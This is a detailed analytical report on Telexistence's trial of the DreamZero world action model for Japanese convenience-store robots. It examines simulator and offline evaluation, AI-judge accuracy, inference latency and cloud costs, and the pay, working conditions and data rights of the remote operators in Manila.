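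AWS gives no score for DreamZero before fine-tuning either. Ye and colleagues report that the model showed "non-trivial performance" in Genie Sim without training on any of the simulator's data, so some of the 45% may come from what the model could do before fine-tuning.

### An AI model as the judge

The team determined which attempts had succeeded by using an AI model that processes images and text. In the method Yin and colleagues describe, the model receives the task requirements and a series of images from the attempt, then outputs a verdict with reasons. This means people don't have to watch hundreds of videos.

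A simulator tracks the position of every block, so a short program could replace the AI judge by checking whether the right block had left the table. But an AI judge could later assess a physical robot, where no software has that information.

AWS says the judge's verdicts were "coherent", but doesn't say how often a person would have agreed with them. The task depends on colour, and the AI that screened the team's recordings had trouble telling blue from purple. A judge built on a similar model might accept the wrong block.

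Even a fairly good judge changes the measured success rate:

reported rate = s · (1 − m) + (1 − s) · f

Here s is the true success rate, m is the share of successes that the judge rejects and f is the share of failures that it accepts. With a true rate of 40%, m of 5% and f of 10%, the reported rate would be 44%. That is accurate enough to tell a poor policy from a good one, but less useful for comparing two similar policies, because the errors may not affect both equally. For example, a judge that can't distinguish colours would overrate a policy that often takes the wrong colour more than one that picks the right block and drops it.

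The model trained on real recordings scored 0%, so the judge did not accept any of its failures. This is only a weak check on the judge, because those failures may have been obvious, with the arm nowhere near a block. A person could test the judge properly by watching about 50 attempts, including some with blue and purple blocks, and comparing their own verdict with the judge's on each one.

### Why the model trained on real recordings scored zero

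To find out why this model never succeeded, the team compared the joint angles in 21 real episodes with those in the simulator. AWS reports that the joints moved through different ranges, the numbers were on different scales, and the real recordings covered only the right arm. There was also no joint mapping to match each joint on the physical robot to its counterpart on the virtual one.

The missing mapping alone could have caused the failure, since a number that controls the elbow on one robot might control the wrist on the other.

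Recording only the right arm left the model with no examples of the left arm reaching for anything. It may also have distorted the scaling. An arm that hardly moves during the recordings has a very narrow range, perhaps 0.01 radians. If the virtual arm rests 0.2 radians from the recorded position, the difference is 20 times the range, and the model may receive a very large number for an arm that is hanging still.

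AWS concludes that these differences, along with the noisy episodes, "fully explained the gap". They are certainly enough to explain it, but the team does not report correcting them one at a time and rerunning the test, so nobody knows how much each contributed. In particular, the 0% result is almost no evidence about whether the bad recordings did any harm, because a model trained on perfect recordings would probably have failed too.

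Yin and colleagues show that a policy trained on real recordings can work in this simulator. They trained π0.5 on 500 real episodes per task from a G1 and tested it on a physical G1 and a virtual one. Across eight tasks, it averaged 0.75 on both. On the colour-selection task, the version trained on only 200 real episodes scored 0.45 in the simulator and 0.53 on the physical robot. Their virtual robot matched the physical one, which suggests that Telexistence's team mainly had a set-up problem. However, π0.5 is a VLA, and DreamZero might have more trouble with artificial images because it also has to predict them.

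The team could check the set-up without using DreamZero. Yang and colleagues replay a physical robot's recorded movements in the simulator to see whether the virtual robot does the same thing. If the real robot picked up a block but the same movements send the virtual arm somewhere else, the joints don't match, and training won't fix that.

Nobody ran this model on the physical TX-G2, so the 0% does not measure how it would do there. It could do much better, because the recordings came from that robot and the joints would match automatically, but it could also do badly, because it had little training and fewer than 100 good recordings to learn from. Telexistence would have learned more from an afternoon's trial on a real table than it did from the simulator, although controlling the robot from a data centre would have added a delay.

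### How well the simulator predicts real results

There is good evidence that Genie Sim's scores reflect real performance when the virtual robot matches the real one. Yin and colleagues trained π0.5 on four sets of data for each of four tasks, then tested each version 50 times in the simulator and 50 times on a real G1. The simulated scores accounted for 93% of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.931).

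Telexistence mainly needs to know whether the simulator can correctly rank two policies on the same task. The detailed scores are encouraging. In all four tasks, the simulator scores put the four versions of π0.5 in the same order as the physical robot scores, apart from one tie.

Yang and colleagues, from the same group, extended the comparison in November 2026 to 22 combinations of robot and task, including folding clothes. Eight of these came from the earlier study. People scored the physical attempts and software scored the simulated ones. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, and differed by 0.04 on average.

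A high correlation across many tasks is partly to be expected, because a task that is easy in the simulator is usually easy on the real robot too. The differences on individual tasks are a better guide to how far to trust a single result. The simulator's results ranged from 0.11 too low to 0.08 too high, so a gap of ten percentage points between two policies could be within its error. If the error affects both policies equally, the simulator will still rank them correctly, but the tests can't show that this holds for a VLA and a WAM, because every policy tested was a version of π0.5. The developers also tested their own simulator, and a team without their experience may not match a real scene as closely.

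Yang and colleagues also tested whether calibrating the virtual robot helps. On one two-armed robot, they moved each joint at different speeds, measured the current the motors drew, and used this to estimate 98 values per arm for properties such as friction and weight. Across 14 tasks on the newly tested robots, calibration reduced the average gap between simulated and real scores from 0.055 to 0.044. The gap shrank on eight tasks, stayed the same on five and grew on one.

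The gain is modest, and the scores were already close before it. Telexistence would gain far more from matching the joints than from measuring their friction.

### Testing the checkout task without a simulator

For picking up a bottle at the till, the team had only recordings. It used an offline test, in which DreamZero receives the camera images from a recorded episode and predicts the movements, and software compares these with what the operator did. The usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE):

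MSE = average of (predicted angle − recorded angle)²

The team averaged the squared errors over all the time steps, for each joint and overall. Squaring makes all errors positive and gives large ones more weight, so an error of 0.1 radians counts 100 times as much as one of 0.01.

Training for 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 reduced the average mean squared error (MSE) by 55.6%. The typical error, which is the square root of the MSE, fell by about a third. AWS does not publish the errors themselves, so readers can't tell how accurate the model was before or after the extra training.

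AWS shows the individual joints for one episode. Most of the joints that moved became more accurate with longer training, especially J14 and J15, but J7 and J10 became less accurate. AWS doesn't identify these joints, so it's unclear how much the lost accuracy matters. A small loss in the gripper could make the robot drop the bottle, while the same loss in a joint that hardly affects the grasp would not matter. It's also unclear from one episode whether the same joints got worse in the other 691.

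AWS doesn't say whether the team kept the test episodes out of the training data. If the training data included them, some of the improvement could come from the model memorising those recordings, which would not help a robot when the bottle is in a new position.

A larger problem is that the MSE doesn't depend on when an error happens. Suppose one joint is off by 0.01 radians at each of 100 steps. The squared errors add up to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so the MSE is 0.0001. If the joint is instead perfect at 99 steps and off by 0.1 radians at the grasp, the single squared error is 0.01, and the MSE is again 0.0001.

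If the joint is a shoulder and the hand is 60 cm away, the steady error moves the hand by about 6 mm, which a gripper closing around a bottle can usually tolerate. If the arm followed the command fully, the single error would move the hand by 6 cm, enough to miss the bottle or knock it over.

The measure can also give good movements a poor score. If the model reaches around a can on the opposite side from the operator, the offline test counts this as a large error even if the grasp would succeed.

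Robocurve's test on YAM recordings shows how an average can hide such differences. It compared DreamZero with two VLAs on the same 20 moments from recordings that it had kept out of training:

| Model | Mean squared error | Median squared error | Training examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 10.2 million |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | About 5.1 million |
| DreamZero | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.38 million |

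The two models' mean errors are almost the same, at about 0.05 radians, or three degrees. π0.5 matched the operator more closely than DreamZero at 16 of the 20 moments, but a few large misses raised its average. Which model would pick up more objects depends on whether those misses happened during a grasp. Robocurve warns against ranking the models on 20 samples. More interestingly, it found that DreamZero reached a similar error after processing far fewer examples, although the training methods also differed.

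AWS acknowledges that offline tests have limits. In the simulator, where the team could measure both offline error and task success, a model with a low error sometimes failed and one with a higher error sometimes succeeded. One reason is that an offline test gives the model the operator's camera images throughout, so small mistakes can't build up. The 55.6% improvement shows that the model was still learning to copy the operators when training stopped, but not how many bottles the robot would have picked up.

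Using the same recordings, the team could score the half-second around each grasp separately and measure the hand's distance from its correct position in centimetres, instead of averaging over joints. These measures would better reflect what matters at a till, though they wouldn't reveal errors that build up.

### What a checkout simulator would need

A simulator for the bottle task is a realistic goal. Genie Sim already includes a similar task called Pack in Supermarket. After training on real recordings, π0.5 scored 1.00 on it in simulation and 0.95 on a physical G1. Yin and colleagues copy a particular place by walking through it with a handheld laser scanner and building a virtual version from the images and measurements. Telexistence could scan one of its test counters in the same way.

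The objects are harder to copy than the room, because the simulator has to calculate what happens when a gripper touches them. Yang and colleagues found settings that let the virtual robot lift a sponge in one physics engine (the software that calculates forces and movement), but the same settings failed in PhysX, the engine in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim. A pen and a shuttlecock rolled away before the gripper closed. Adjusting the contact and damping settings fixed all three, but someone had to do this for each kind of object.

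Rice balls and bags of crisps would be even harder to simulate, because they change shape when a robot grips them. Bottles are much easier, and the trial's checkout task involved only bottles. A simple simulator with one counter, a few bottles and a virtual TX-G2 correctly matched to the real one would have let the team count successes and run its VLA through the same test.

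## Whether the model is fast enough for a shop counter

Even a good checkout simulator could hide how slow a model is, because the simulation can pause while the model computes its next movement, whereas customers and their shopping keep moving in a real shop. Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero, in its basic form on a single chip, took about 5.7 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of movement.

### Why predicting video takes so long

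DreamZero turns noise into video and movements in 16 steps. Each step runs a network with 14 billion parameters twice, once with the instruction and once without. The software exaggerates the difference between the two results so that the model follows the instruction more closely. An action chunk therefore takes 32 passes through the network, at nearly 0.2 seconds each.

Many VLAs also remove noise in steps, but they repeat much less of the work. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes π0, which has about 2.7 billion parameters and preceded π0.5. It processes images and language once per chunk, and only the 300 million parameters that generate movements run ten times.

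Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero saved little time by generating only the movements and leaving out the video, because its running time depends mostly on the number of steps and the depth of the network.

### Moving while the model calculates

The simplest controller would take pictures of the counter, wait for the model, carry out the chunk and then stop to take new pictures. DreamZero's software avoids the stops by having the robot carry out one chunk while the model calculates the next from the latest images. When the new chunk arrives, the controller skips the movements whose time has already passed.

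If each calculation starts when the last one ends, a chunk has to last at least as long as two calculations. The beginning of the chunk is already out of date when the robot receives it, because that time passed during the first calculation. The rest has to keep the robot moving until the second is finished. With chunks of 1.6 seconds, a calculation can therefore take at most 0.8 seconds. NVIDIA set a stricter target of about 200 milliseconds, because a robot can move without pausing and still react too late.

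### How NVIDIA cut 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds

Ye and colleagues give the total speed-up on GB200 chips after each change, compared with the basic version on an older H100. The times below are calculated from those figures.

| Change, in the order added | Total speed-up | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version on a GB200 | 1.1× | 5.2 s |
| Two chips share the two passes | 1.8× | 3.2 s |
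| Caching | 5.4× | 1.1 s |
| Compilation | 10.9× | 0.52 s |
| Faster low-level routines | 14.8× | 0.39 s |
| Rounding to 4-bit numbers | 16.6× | 0.34 s |
| DreamZero-Flash | 38× | 0.15 s |

Caching brings the largest gain. The network often predicts velocities that point almost the same way from one step to the next. When it does, the software reuses the last velocity for a few steps instead of running the network again. On average, the network runs on only four of the 16 steps.

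In the basic version, the graphics chip often sits idle until the main processor sends it the next small operation. Compilation removes this wait by merging small operations into larger ones and recording the whole sequence for the chip to replay. Unlike caching and rounding, compilation doesn't change the mathematics, though Ye and colleagues report that those two methods cause little loss of quality.

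DreamZero-Flash needs extra training. Ordinary DreamZero trains on video and movements with equal amounts of noise. To finish in a single step, it would have to produce clean movements while the video was still mostly noise, which it has not learned to do. DreamZero-Flash trains with a separate noise schedule for each. The movements get any amount of noise, but the video gets a lot, so the recording makes up only 12.5% of the mixture on average instead of 50%.

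On table clearing, DreamZero got 83% of the way through the task with four steps, at 350 milliseconds per chunk. With one step and no extra training, it took 150 milliseconds per chunk, but progress fell to 52%. DreamZero-Flash also took 150 milliseconds per chunk and got 74% of the way through. The standard errors were 6 points for the four-step version and 10 for each of the others, so the nine-point gap between Flash and the four-step version could be chance. If the gap is real, a shop using Flash would get faster reactions but more unfinished jobs.

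### What AWS's 583 milliseconds means

AWS reports about 583 milliseconds "per step" on its B200 server, and calls this "near the range needed for real-time control". It does not define a step, but probably means one complete call to the model. The instructions for the public DreamZero code list a similar time, about 0.6 seconds per call on GB200 chips, and about three seconds on H100s. If AWS meant one of the four denoising steps instead, a chunk would take 2.3 seconds to generate, which is longer than the movements in it last and so not near real time.

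A second assumption is that the team kept NVIDIA's chunk length for the AgiBot G1, which is 48 movements at 30 a second. In that case, about 17 of the 48 movements pass before the new ones arrive. The robot then has about a second of movement left, which is longer than the 0.58-second wait for the next chunk, so it can keep going.

The robot would react slowly, though. If a customer moved a bottle just after the cameras took their pictures, the model would finish one calculation before starting another that included the change. The robot could take almost 1.2 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds at NVIDIA's best speed. AWS's figure is nearly three times NVIDIA's target, so "near" overstates how close it is.

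The other server AWS tested, with RTX PRO 6000 chips, was about eight times slower. On the same assumptions, it would need about 4.7 seconds per call, and every movement would be out of date by the time it arrived. The robot would have to wait for each chunk and would stand still about three-quarters of the time, so a bottle pick that should take ten seconds would take more than 40.

The team could probably make the B200 server faster. The speedups AWS lists include caching, compilation, separate noise for the video and a cut from 16 steps to four, but not 4-bit rounding or sharing the two passes between chips. If going from four steps to one gave the gain NVIDIA measured, the time would fall from 583 milliseconds to about 250. AWS does not say whether the model that scored 45% in the simulator used any of the listed speedups, so the fast version may be less accurate.

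### When a slow reaction matters

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealtimeWAM*, ran the same WAM, OpenWAM, at two speeds on a physical robot arm, with 50 attempts per task at each speed:

| Task | At about 641 ms | At about 65 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Hang up a mug from a level table | 82% | 82% |
| Move a carrot from a conveyor to a plate | 66% | 96% |
| Move a tennis ball from a conveyor to a bowl | 16% | 76% |
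| Stack three shuttlecocks on a conveyor | 4% | 68% |
| Catch a rolling can and put it in a bowl | 0% | 32% |

The conveyor moved only about a centimetre during a slow calculation and a millimetre during a fast one. In these tests, the robot succeeded much less often when the calculation took more than about 90 milliseconds. The robot waited for each calculation to finish, so DreamZero's overlapping method might have done better, but it would still have relied on old pictures.

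Most bottles on a shop counter stand still, like the mug, so 583 milliseconds may be fast enough for them. The robot would have more trouble if a bottle rolled or a customer pushed the shopping towards it. The trial didn't test either situation.

Simulators can miss the effect of delay. In Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, making OpenWAM more than ten times faster barely changed its success rate, from 87.9% to 87.4%, presumably because the virtual objects stayed still while the model computed. If objects in Genie Sim also stayed still during Telexistence's trial, delay did not lower the 45% success rate.

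### What running in the cloud adds

Distance matters little on a good connection. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a wired connection to a nearby data centre adds about 20 milliseconds to a call, while a 4G connection to a distant one adds about 270. If AWS's 583 milliseconds cover only the calculation, the 4G call would take about 850 milliseconds in total. The robot would pause briefly between chunks unless the software sent the next images before the previous reply arrived.

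Other WAMs already run from cloud servers. *Motubrain* (2026) controls robots this way at 11 calls a second, and its speed-ups changed average success rates by less than one percentage point.

An outage is harder to deal with. Each call takes 583 milliseconds, and if a reply came more than about 0.4 seconds late, the robot would run out of movements. The TX SCARA drinks robot runs its models on board, so it can keep working without the internet until it needs an operator. A checkout robot controlled from the cloud would stop in the middle of a customer's shopping. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) proposes having a very small model on the robot predict some of the movements between occasional calls to a remote VLA. A similar setup might at least let a robot finish putting down a bottle during an outage.

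AWS does not give an hourly price for the servers. Robocurve's training run on eight B200 chips works out to about $50 an hour. At that rate, running two chips around the clock would cost about $9,000 a month, and running the full eight-chip server would cost about $36,000. If the franchise owner who complained about the drinks robot is right, either amount is many times what most FamilyMart stores earn in a month.

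Sharing a server between shops would reduce the cost only slightly at this speed. Two robots taking turns would each get a new chunk every 1.17 seconds, slightly too late to keep both moving. Shops could still share if their robots were busy at different times, but many shops have the same lunchtime rush.

### VLAs on a computer in the shop

A VLA can run on far cheaper hardware. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* explains how to run NVIDIA's three-billion-parameter VLA on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot. Compilation, rounding and reusing repeated calculations cut the time per call from about 126 milliseconds to 40, with no measurable loss in task success. Those times are for one camera, and Telexistence's robot has three. Jiang and colleagues estimate that π0 with three cameras would take 53 milliseconds on the same computer, though real software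 usually runs somewhat slower than their estimates.

Some VLAs are much slower. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open models on a Jetson Thor without optional speed-ups. The times ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. They depended mainly on how often a model had to repeat a calculation to produce its movements, while the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation. The slowest model, VLA-0, generates its movements as 208 pieces of text, one after another.

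DreamZero would fit on a Jetson, since its base model's weights take up about 28 GB of the Jetson's 128 GB of memory, but speed is the obstacle. Jiang and colleagues estimate that even a VLA with 16.7 billion parameters could make only about two calls a second on a Jetson, and DreamZero repeats far more of its network on each call.

A shop could also keep a more powerful computer in the back room. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a nearby server with a high-end graphics chip can respond up to about three times as fast as a Jetson on the robot, even over Wi-Fi, and that one server can control several robots. This would suit a checkout, where the robot stays in one place and can use a cable. The robot would also keep working without the internet, and pictures of customers would not have to leave the building. But someone would have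 to buy and maintain a computer for every shop.

A policy that learns from demonstrations tends to copy the operators' pace, so faster calculations wouldn't necessarily make a robot bag shopping faster. If the operators worked slowly because the robot was awkward to steer, a better chip would not help.

### Faster world action models

Several WAMs published since February are fast enough to run in a shop. Liu and colleagues cut OpenWAM's latency from 673 milliseconds to 63 without retraining the model, in simulated tests on a single RTX 4090 gaming card with extra memory. Their software starts predicting before it has finished processing the camera images, and reuses earlier results for parts of the picture that haven't changed. It also uses fewer steps for large movements and more for small adjustments, which need greater precision.

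The same software cut the running time of Fast-WAM, which skips predicting the future, from 214 milliseconds to 24. But on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark with altered scenes, the sped-up Fast-WAM succeeded in 51% of attempts and OpenWAM in 64%. This gap fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that prediction helps in unfamiliar conditions, though the two models also differ in other ways. Both are fast enough for the conveyor, so a shop would have little reason to give up prediction for the extra speed.

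*W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model only to train a smaller network, which then controls the robot alone. The smaller network learns to produce movements while matching some of the video model's internal calculations. It took 55 milliseconds per call on an A100, an older data-centre chip, and needed only about 6 GB of memory. It succeeded in 95.9% of attempts at the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 84.4% without the video model as a teacher and 96.9% for π0.5. Zhang, Mu and colleagues acknowledge that it may cope less well with large changes, and handling those is the main reason to choose a WAM.

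NVIDIA is also moving from DreamZero to newer models. *Sparse-WAM* (2026) tested a speed-up on two of them, Cosmos 3 Nano Policy and Cosmos 3 Edge, using one RTX 4090. According to NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?*, its next general robot model, GR00T 2, is a WAM that builds on the DreamZero research. Telexistence could run its recordings and tests on one of these smaller or newer models instead of paying for B200 chips in every shop. It would have to retest accuracy as well as speed, since the smaller version of DreamZero did much worse than the full one.

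## The people who steer, record and check

Even with faster chips, the robots would still need people to show them what to do, check the recordings and help when a drink falls over. Most of the published information about these people concerns an office in Manila, whose staff look after the drinks robots. Far less has been published about who made the checkout recordings.

### What the work involves

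An operator who looks after drinks robots spends much of the shift watching a screen and takes over only when something goes wrong. If a can falls over, it doesn't matter much how clumsily the operator fixes it, as long as the can ends up standing.

Recording demonstrations is different because the operator steers the robot the whole time, and the goal is to record the movement. A demonstrator may pick up the same bottle repeatedly for a whole shift and has to do it cleanly every time.

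Owens suggests that the trial's screening results describe two jobs, recording demonstrations and checking them. Retailers have neither today, and Owens expects both to need standards, training and a pay rate. The trial's reviewers rejected half the episodes. If a company paid only for accepted episodes, demonstrators would lose half their pay at that rejection rate, sometimes because of someone else's stray hand. With an hourly wage, the company would bear that cost. Telexistence does not appear to have said how it pays its demonstrators.

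### Astro Robotics in Manila

The Philippine company Astro Robotics employs the remote operators. In a passage quoted by Human Progress, Rest of World reported in October 2025 that around 60 of them monitored the robots around the clock from an office building in Manila's financial district. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* summarises the same report and adds that each operator manages up to 50 robots and earns about $250 to $315 a month.

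Fifty robots per operator is a maximum, and the average is probably much lower. If the 60 operators each work 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any moment, or one for about every 21 of the 300 robots.

Even 21 robots would be too many for one operator if the reported 4% takeover rate were a share of time. The operator would be steering for about 50 minutes of every hour, and an operator with 50 robots would have an average of two needing steering at once. Rest of World describes only occasional rescues, so the 4% probably measures something else.

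Astro is still small. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) reported more than thirty staff in December 2023, so the number had roughly doubled by Rest of World's report. Astro Robotics' *Robot Operator*, a later, undated job advert, mentions more than 100 stores with the TX GHOST and plans for hundreds more. When Telexistence announced the nationwide rollout in November 2026, it mentioned remote operators but not Manila, Astro or how many people do the work. Rest of World's figures may therefore be out of date.

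Astro Robotics and Telexistence are closer than an ordinary supplier and customer. Manila Bulletin calls their relationship an exclusive partnership, but Astro's 2023 advert, *VR Operator*, describes Astro as "our local Philippines corporation". This could matter to an operator with a complaint, because Astro signs the employment contract but Telexistence designs the robots and uses the recordings.

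In a 2019 publication, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government imagined convenience-store robots with operators abroad, whose different time zones would let the shops stay open all night. Manila is only one hour behind Tokyo, so someone there has to work through the night too. Its main attraction is the lower cost.

### How the pay compares

Outsource Accelerator says the operators earn about as much as call-centre agents. The 2023 advert offered ₱15,000 to ₱16,000 a month for eight-hour shifts in the office, with health insurance, paid training and overtime pay. DigiconAsia reports that Tesla has paid people much more to steer its robots, at $25 to $48 an hour.

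| Work | Pay | Approximate hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Astro operator, 2023 advert | ₱15,000–16,000 a month | $1.60–1.70 |
| Astro operator, October 2025 | $250–315 a month | $1.40–1.80 |
| Metro Manila minimum wage from July 2025 | ₱695 a day | $1.50 |
| Tokyo minimum wage from October 2025 | ¥1,226 an hour | $8 |
| Tesla operator | $25–48 an hour | $25–48 |

The hourly figures use exchange rates from the time and assume five eight-hour days a week. By these figures, the Manila operators earn close to the legal minimum wage. The bottom of their range falls just below it, but the conversion is rough enough to explain the gap.

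This weakens the claim that the operation brings a better kind of job to the Philippines. Juan Paolo Villonco, Astro's founder, told Manila Bulletin that the company could offer many "technology-related jobs" and make the country known for them. The work does involve technology, and operators report problems to the engineers. Outsource Accelerator also considers it more technical than content moderation, which foreign companies also often outsource to the Philippines. But the 2023 advert required no experience of virtual reality, and listed call-centre and spreadsheet experience among the qualifications. It describes an entry-level office job, and the pay is in line with that.

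The low pay also matters to the business. Sixty operators earning $250 to $315 a month cost $15,000 to $18,900 in total, or about $50 to $63 a month for each of 300 robots. At Tokyo's minimum wage, the same hours would cost about $280 per robot.

Telexistence said a robot saves a store one to three hours of work a day, which at the same wage is worth about $250 to $750 a month. If a robot saves only one hour, operators in Tokyo would cost more than the store saves, even before counting the cost of the robot. If it saves three, Telexistence could afford to hire in Tokyo or pay its Manila staff considerably more. The calculation leaves out managers, office rent and employers' contributions.

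### The labour shortage and the border

The case for remote work starts with Japan's shrinking population. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* that the population is likely to fall by almost 11 million by 2040. Villonco told Rest of World that people to stack shelves are hard to find in Japan, and that anyone willing is "going to be very expensive".

That second remark partly supports the critics. If people would stack shelves for higher pay, shops are short of workers at the wage they offer, and remote operators let them avoid raising it. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a think tank in Manila, says technology companies are in a "race to the bottom" for cheap labour. But the shops may not have much choice, because a franchise that earns less than 100,000 yen a month, as one owner claimed most do, can't raise wages much before it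 loses money.

Shops could also hire more people from abroad, but Japan has been cautious about expanding immigration, and Villonco presents the robots as a way around this. Roquet (2020) objected to this use of the technology in *Telepresence Enclosure*, before the Manila operation existed. He argued that rich countries could use remote robots to draw on the physical labour of people they keep outside their borders. A Filipino who moved to Tokyo to stack shelves would earn Japanese wages and could look for a better job there, but someone who does part of the same work from Manila can do neither.

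Whether the operators are badly off therefore depends on the alternative. They earn about the same per hour as they would in a local call centre and about a fifth of what a shop job in Tokyo pays, though living in Manila is also much cheaper. The call centre is the more realistic alternative for most of them today, and on that comparison Astro does them no obvious harm. Roquet's argument is about the longer term, in which robots could make it easier for Japan to keep its border closed. There is no good evidence yet that they have. A few hundred drinks robots are too few to influence immigration policy much, but a nationwide fleet might.

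### Headset sickness and other strains

Outsource Accelerator lists cybersickness among the risks of the Manila job. Cybersickness is the nausea and dizziness people can feel in a headset when they see movement that their inner ear doesn't sense. It gets worse when the picture lags behind head movements, and remote operation adds lag because the images have to travel to the operator.

The article doesn't say how many operators get sick or how badly. The best evidence comes from Tesla, where people wore headsets and motion-capture suits for seven-hour shifts. According to DigiconAsia, they reported neck and back pain and severe motion sickness.

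The work of Tesla's operators was more like recording demonstrations than looking after a fleet. In Manila, people put on the headset only when a robot needs help, so they probably suffer less. The risk is likely to be greater for the people who record Telexistence's training data, especially on a new robot whose controls still need work. Telexistence's software must register when an operator takes over, so the company could easily count the minutes each person spends in a headset and compare them with sick days.

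Staff turnover figures would also help show whether people find the work bearable, but neither Astro nor Telexistence appears to publish them. The growth from about 30 to 60 staff is weak evidence, because a company can grow while many of its employees leave.

### Whether the operators are training their replacements

Telexistence trains its AI on recordings of operators taking over from the robots. According to Slashdot, this means the operators are training the systems that are supposed to replace them. Telexistence does not dispute this, and describes remote operation as its way into physical AI.

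Even so, the operators won't necessarily lose their jobs soon, because the number of jobs depends on both how many robots there are and how much help each one needs. There are now about five robots for every operator. If a tenth of FamilyMart's 16,500 stores had a robot, the fleet would need about 330 operators at that ratio. Astro's current 60 operators could support that many robots only if each one needed about 80% less help.

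Fast growth could protect the jobs for several years, even if the AI improves a lot. The jobs are at risk later, when most shops that want a robot have one and further improvements reduce the work.

Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, told Rest of World that such workers first lost their job to a machine and now watch the machine do it. He expects people to remain useful in a workforce of humans and robots. People will probably have to handle the strangest failures for a long time, but that could take six people instead of 60.

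Call centres' experience offers robot operators a little reassurance. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people, according to People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure*, and AI is changing jobs from writing to customer service. Yet according to Fortune (2026), the AI boom had still not displaced call-centre workers in India and the Philippines by May 2026. One person quoted in the article expects some companies to keep offering human contact because it makes customers feel seen. Robot operators can't count on this, because shoppers don't know or care who set a fallen can of coffee upright.

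### Who recorded the checkout demonstrations

There is no published report that the people in Manila also made the checkout recordings, and Rest of World's reporting is about robots that restock shelves. Some of the rejected block-picking episodes showed a human hand, so at least one person was beside the robot. That person could have been the operator, or a helper moving the blocks while someone else steered from another room or country.

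Telexistence's staff in Tokyo seem the most likely candidates, because engineers have to be close to a robot that is still in development. But the company could also have used Astro's operators, who already know its controls.

Other companies keep the operators on site. *Japanese Firms Launch AI School for Humanoid Robots* describes a data centre in Narashino, east of Tokyo, with room for 40 Chinese-made humanoids. Operators there use headsets to steer the robots in areas that imitate real workplaces. Five companies, including a maker of herbal medicines and a machinery trader, run the site together because collecting enough data is too difficult for one company. The group wants the robots to be doing simple jobs, such as moving materials, by the end of the 2026 financial year.

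Recording demonstrations takes far more people per robot than looking after a fleet. Forty humanoids recording at once need 40 people to steer them, while about 14 people at a time may be enough for 300 drinks robots. If Telexistence wants the larger and more varied dataset that it says its VLA needs, recording could employ more people than dealing with fallen drinks, at least for a while.

### Selling the recordings

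Telexistence also planned to sell demonstrations to others. On 26 August 2025, it announced a service that would produce recordings to order at a "Motion Data Factory", starting in January 2026. *Launching a Robotic Motion Dataset Generation Service in January 2026* (Telexistence, 2025) lists the intended customers as robot makers, universities and research institutes in Japan, the US and Europe.

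It is unclear whether the service opened. AI Directory says it launched in January 2026, but seems to have reworked the announcement. The site also describes a different product, which turns existing robot footage into a searchable library. Telexistence does not appear to have confirmed the launch or named a customer.

The company has not published a price either, only a formula that multiplies the dataset's length in hours by the complexity of the task, without accounting for quality. A slow demonstrator produces more hours than a quick one for the same work, and cleaning the data is an optional extra, so a customer would want to know whether the basic price includes bad episodes.

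Another seller's prices give some idea of the market. PrismaX's *The service layer for physical AI* lists a price for researchers of $89 a month for 1,500 episodes from its library, or about six cents each. Each task can last up to three minutes, and steering a robot for that long would cost seven to nine cents in wages alone at the Manila operators' rate of pay. A library can charge less than that because it sells the same recording many times. Data made for one customer costs more, and PrismaX negotiates its price separately.

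Until recently, buying such data required private deals that took months, according to Humanoid.guide's *Kinetic Blocks opens its training-data marketplace* (2026). The marketplace opened to selected users on 1 September 2026. It lists datasets with a price, a quality grade and details such as the task, region and number of hours. These details don't cover what the people in the recordings agreed to or what they earned.

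Operators have little claim on the income from their recordings. When Telexistence announced its partnership with Physical Intelligence, it described its remote-operation data as something it alone holds. Operators get an hourly wage, and the company can use their recordings to train its own model, share them with a partner or sell them. Most employment works this way, and a factory worker doesn't get a share of each car either. But a car is sold once, whereas a good recording can keep earning money after the operator has left, and may help make the operator's job unnecessary. Both are arguments for a bonus or a share of sales, but operators on close to the minimum wage are fairly easy to replace, so they are in a weak position to ask for one.

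Telexistence's data might also be worth less than the company hopes, because others give theirs away. AGIBOT, for example, has released its AGIBOT WORLD 2026 dataset for anyone to use. But recordings from real Japanese shops would still be hard to get elsewhere.

Japanese public money also helps pay for this work. The state technology agency NEDO chose Telexistence to develop a specialised AI model for a Japanese-made humanoid, according to NEDO's *ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC） 実施予定先一覧*. That funding gives the government a reason to ask how the company treats the people who train the model.

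### Filming people at work

Owens repeats advice from Human Resources Director that employers who film staff to train robots should treat the filming as workplace monitoring. They should also agree in writing who owns the footage, whether staff get paid for it and whether managers can use it to judge staff performance.

The last point applies even when nobody's face is in the picture. A recording of an operator picking up a bottle remotely mostly shows a robot arm, but if the company stores it under the operator's name, it also shows how fast that person worked and how often they made mistakes. The AI needs only the movements, so the company could remove the names before training.

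The law supports part of this advice. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information requires companies to specify what they will use personal information for and to tell people. Japan's privacy regulator recommends that employers who monitor staff put the purpose in the workplace rules, inform staff and preferably consult their union. The Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 also requires a clear and legitimate purpose, and limits the data to what is necessary for that purpose. A Philippine company that sends personal data abroad remains responsible for it, which matters if recordings made in Manila identify the operator.

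If workers know a camera is there to deter theft, these rules would stop the shop's owner from sending the footage to a robot company without telling the staff about the new purpose. But neither law entitles workers to payment for training data or ownership of it. Those rights have to come from a contract, so the advice to put them in writing is sensible.

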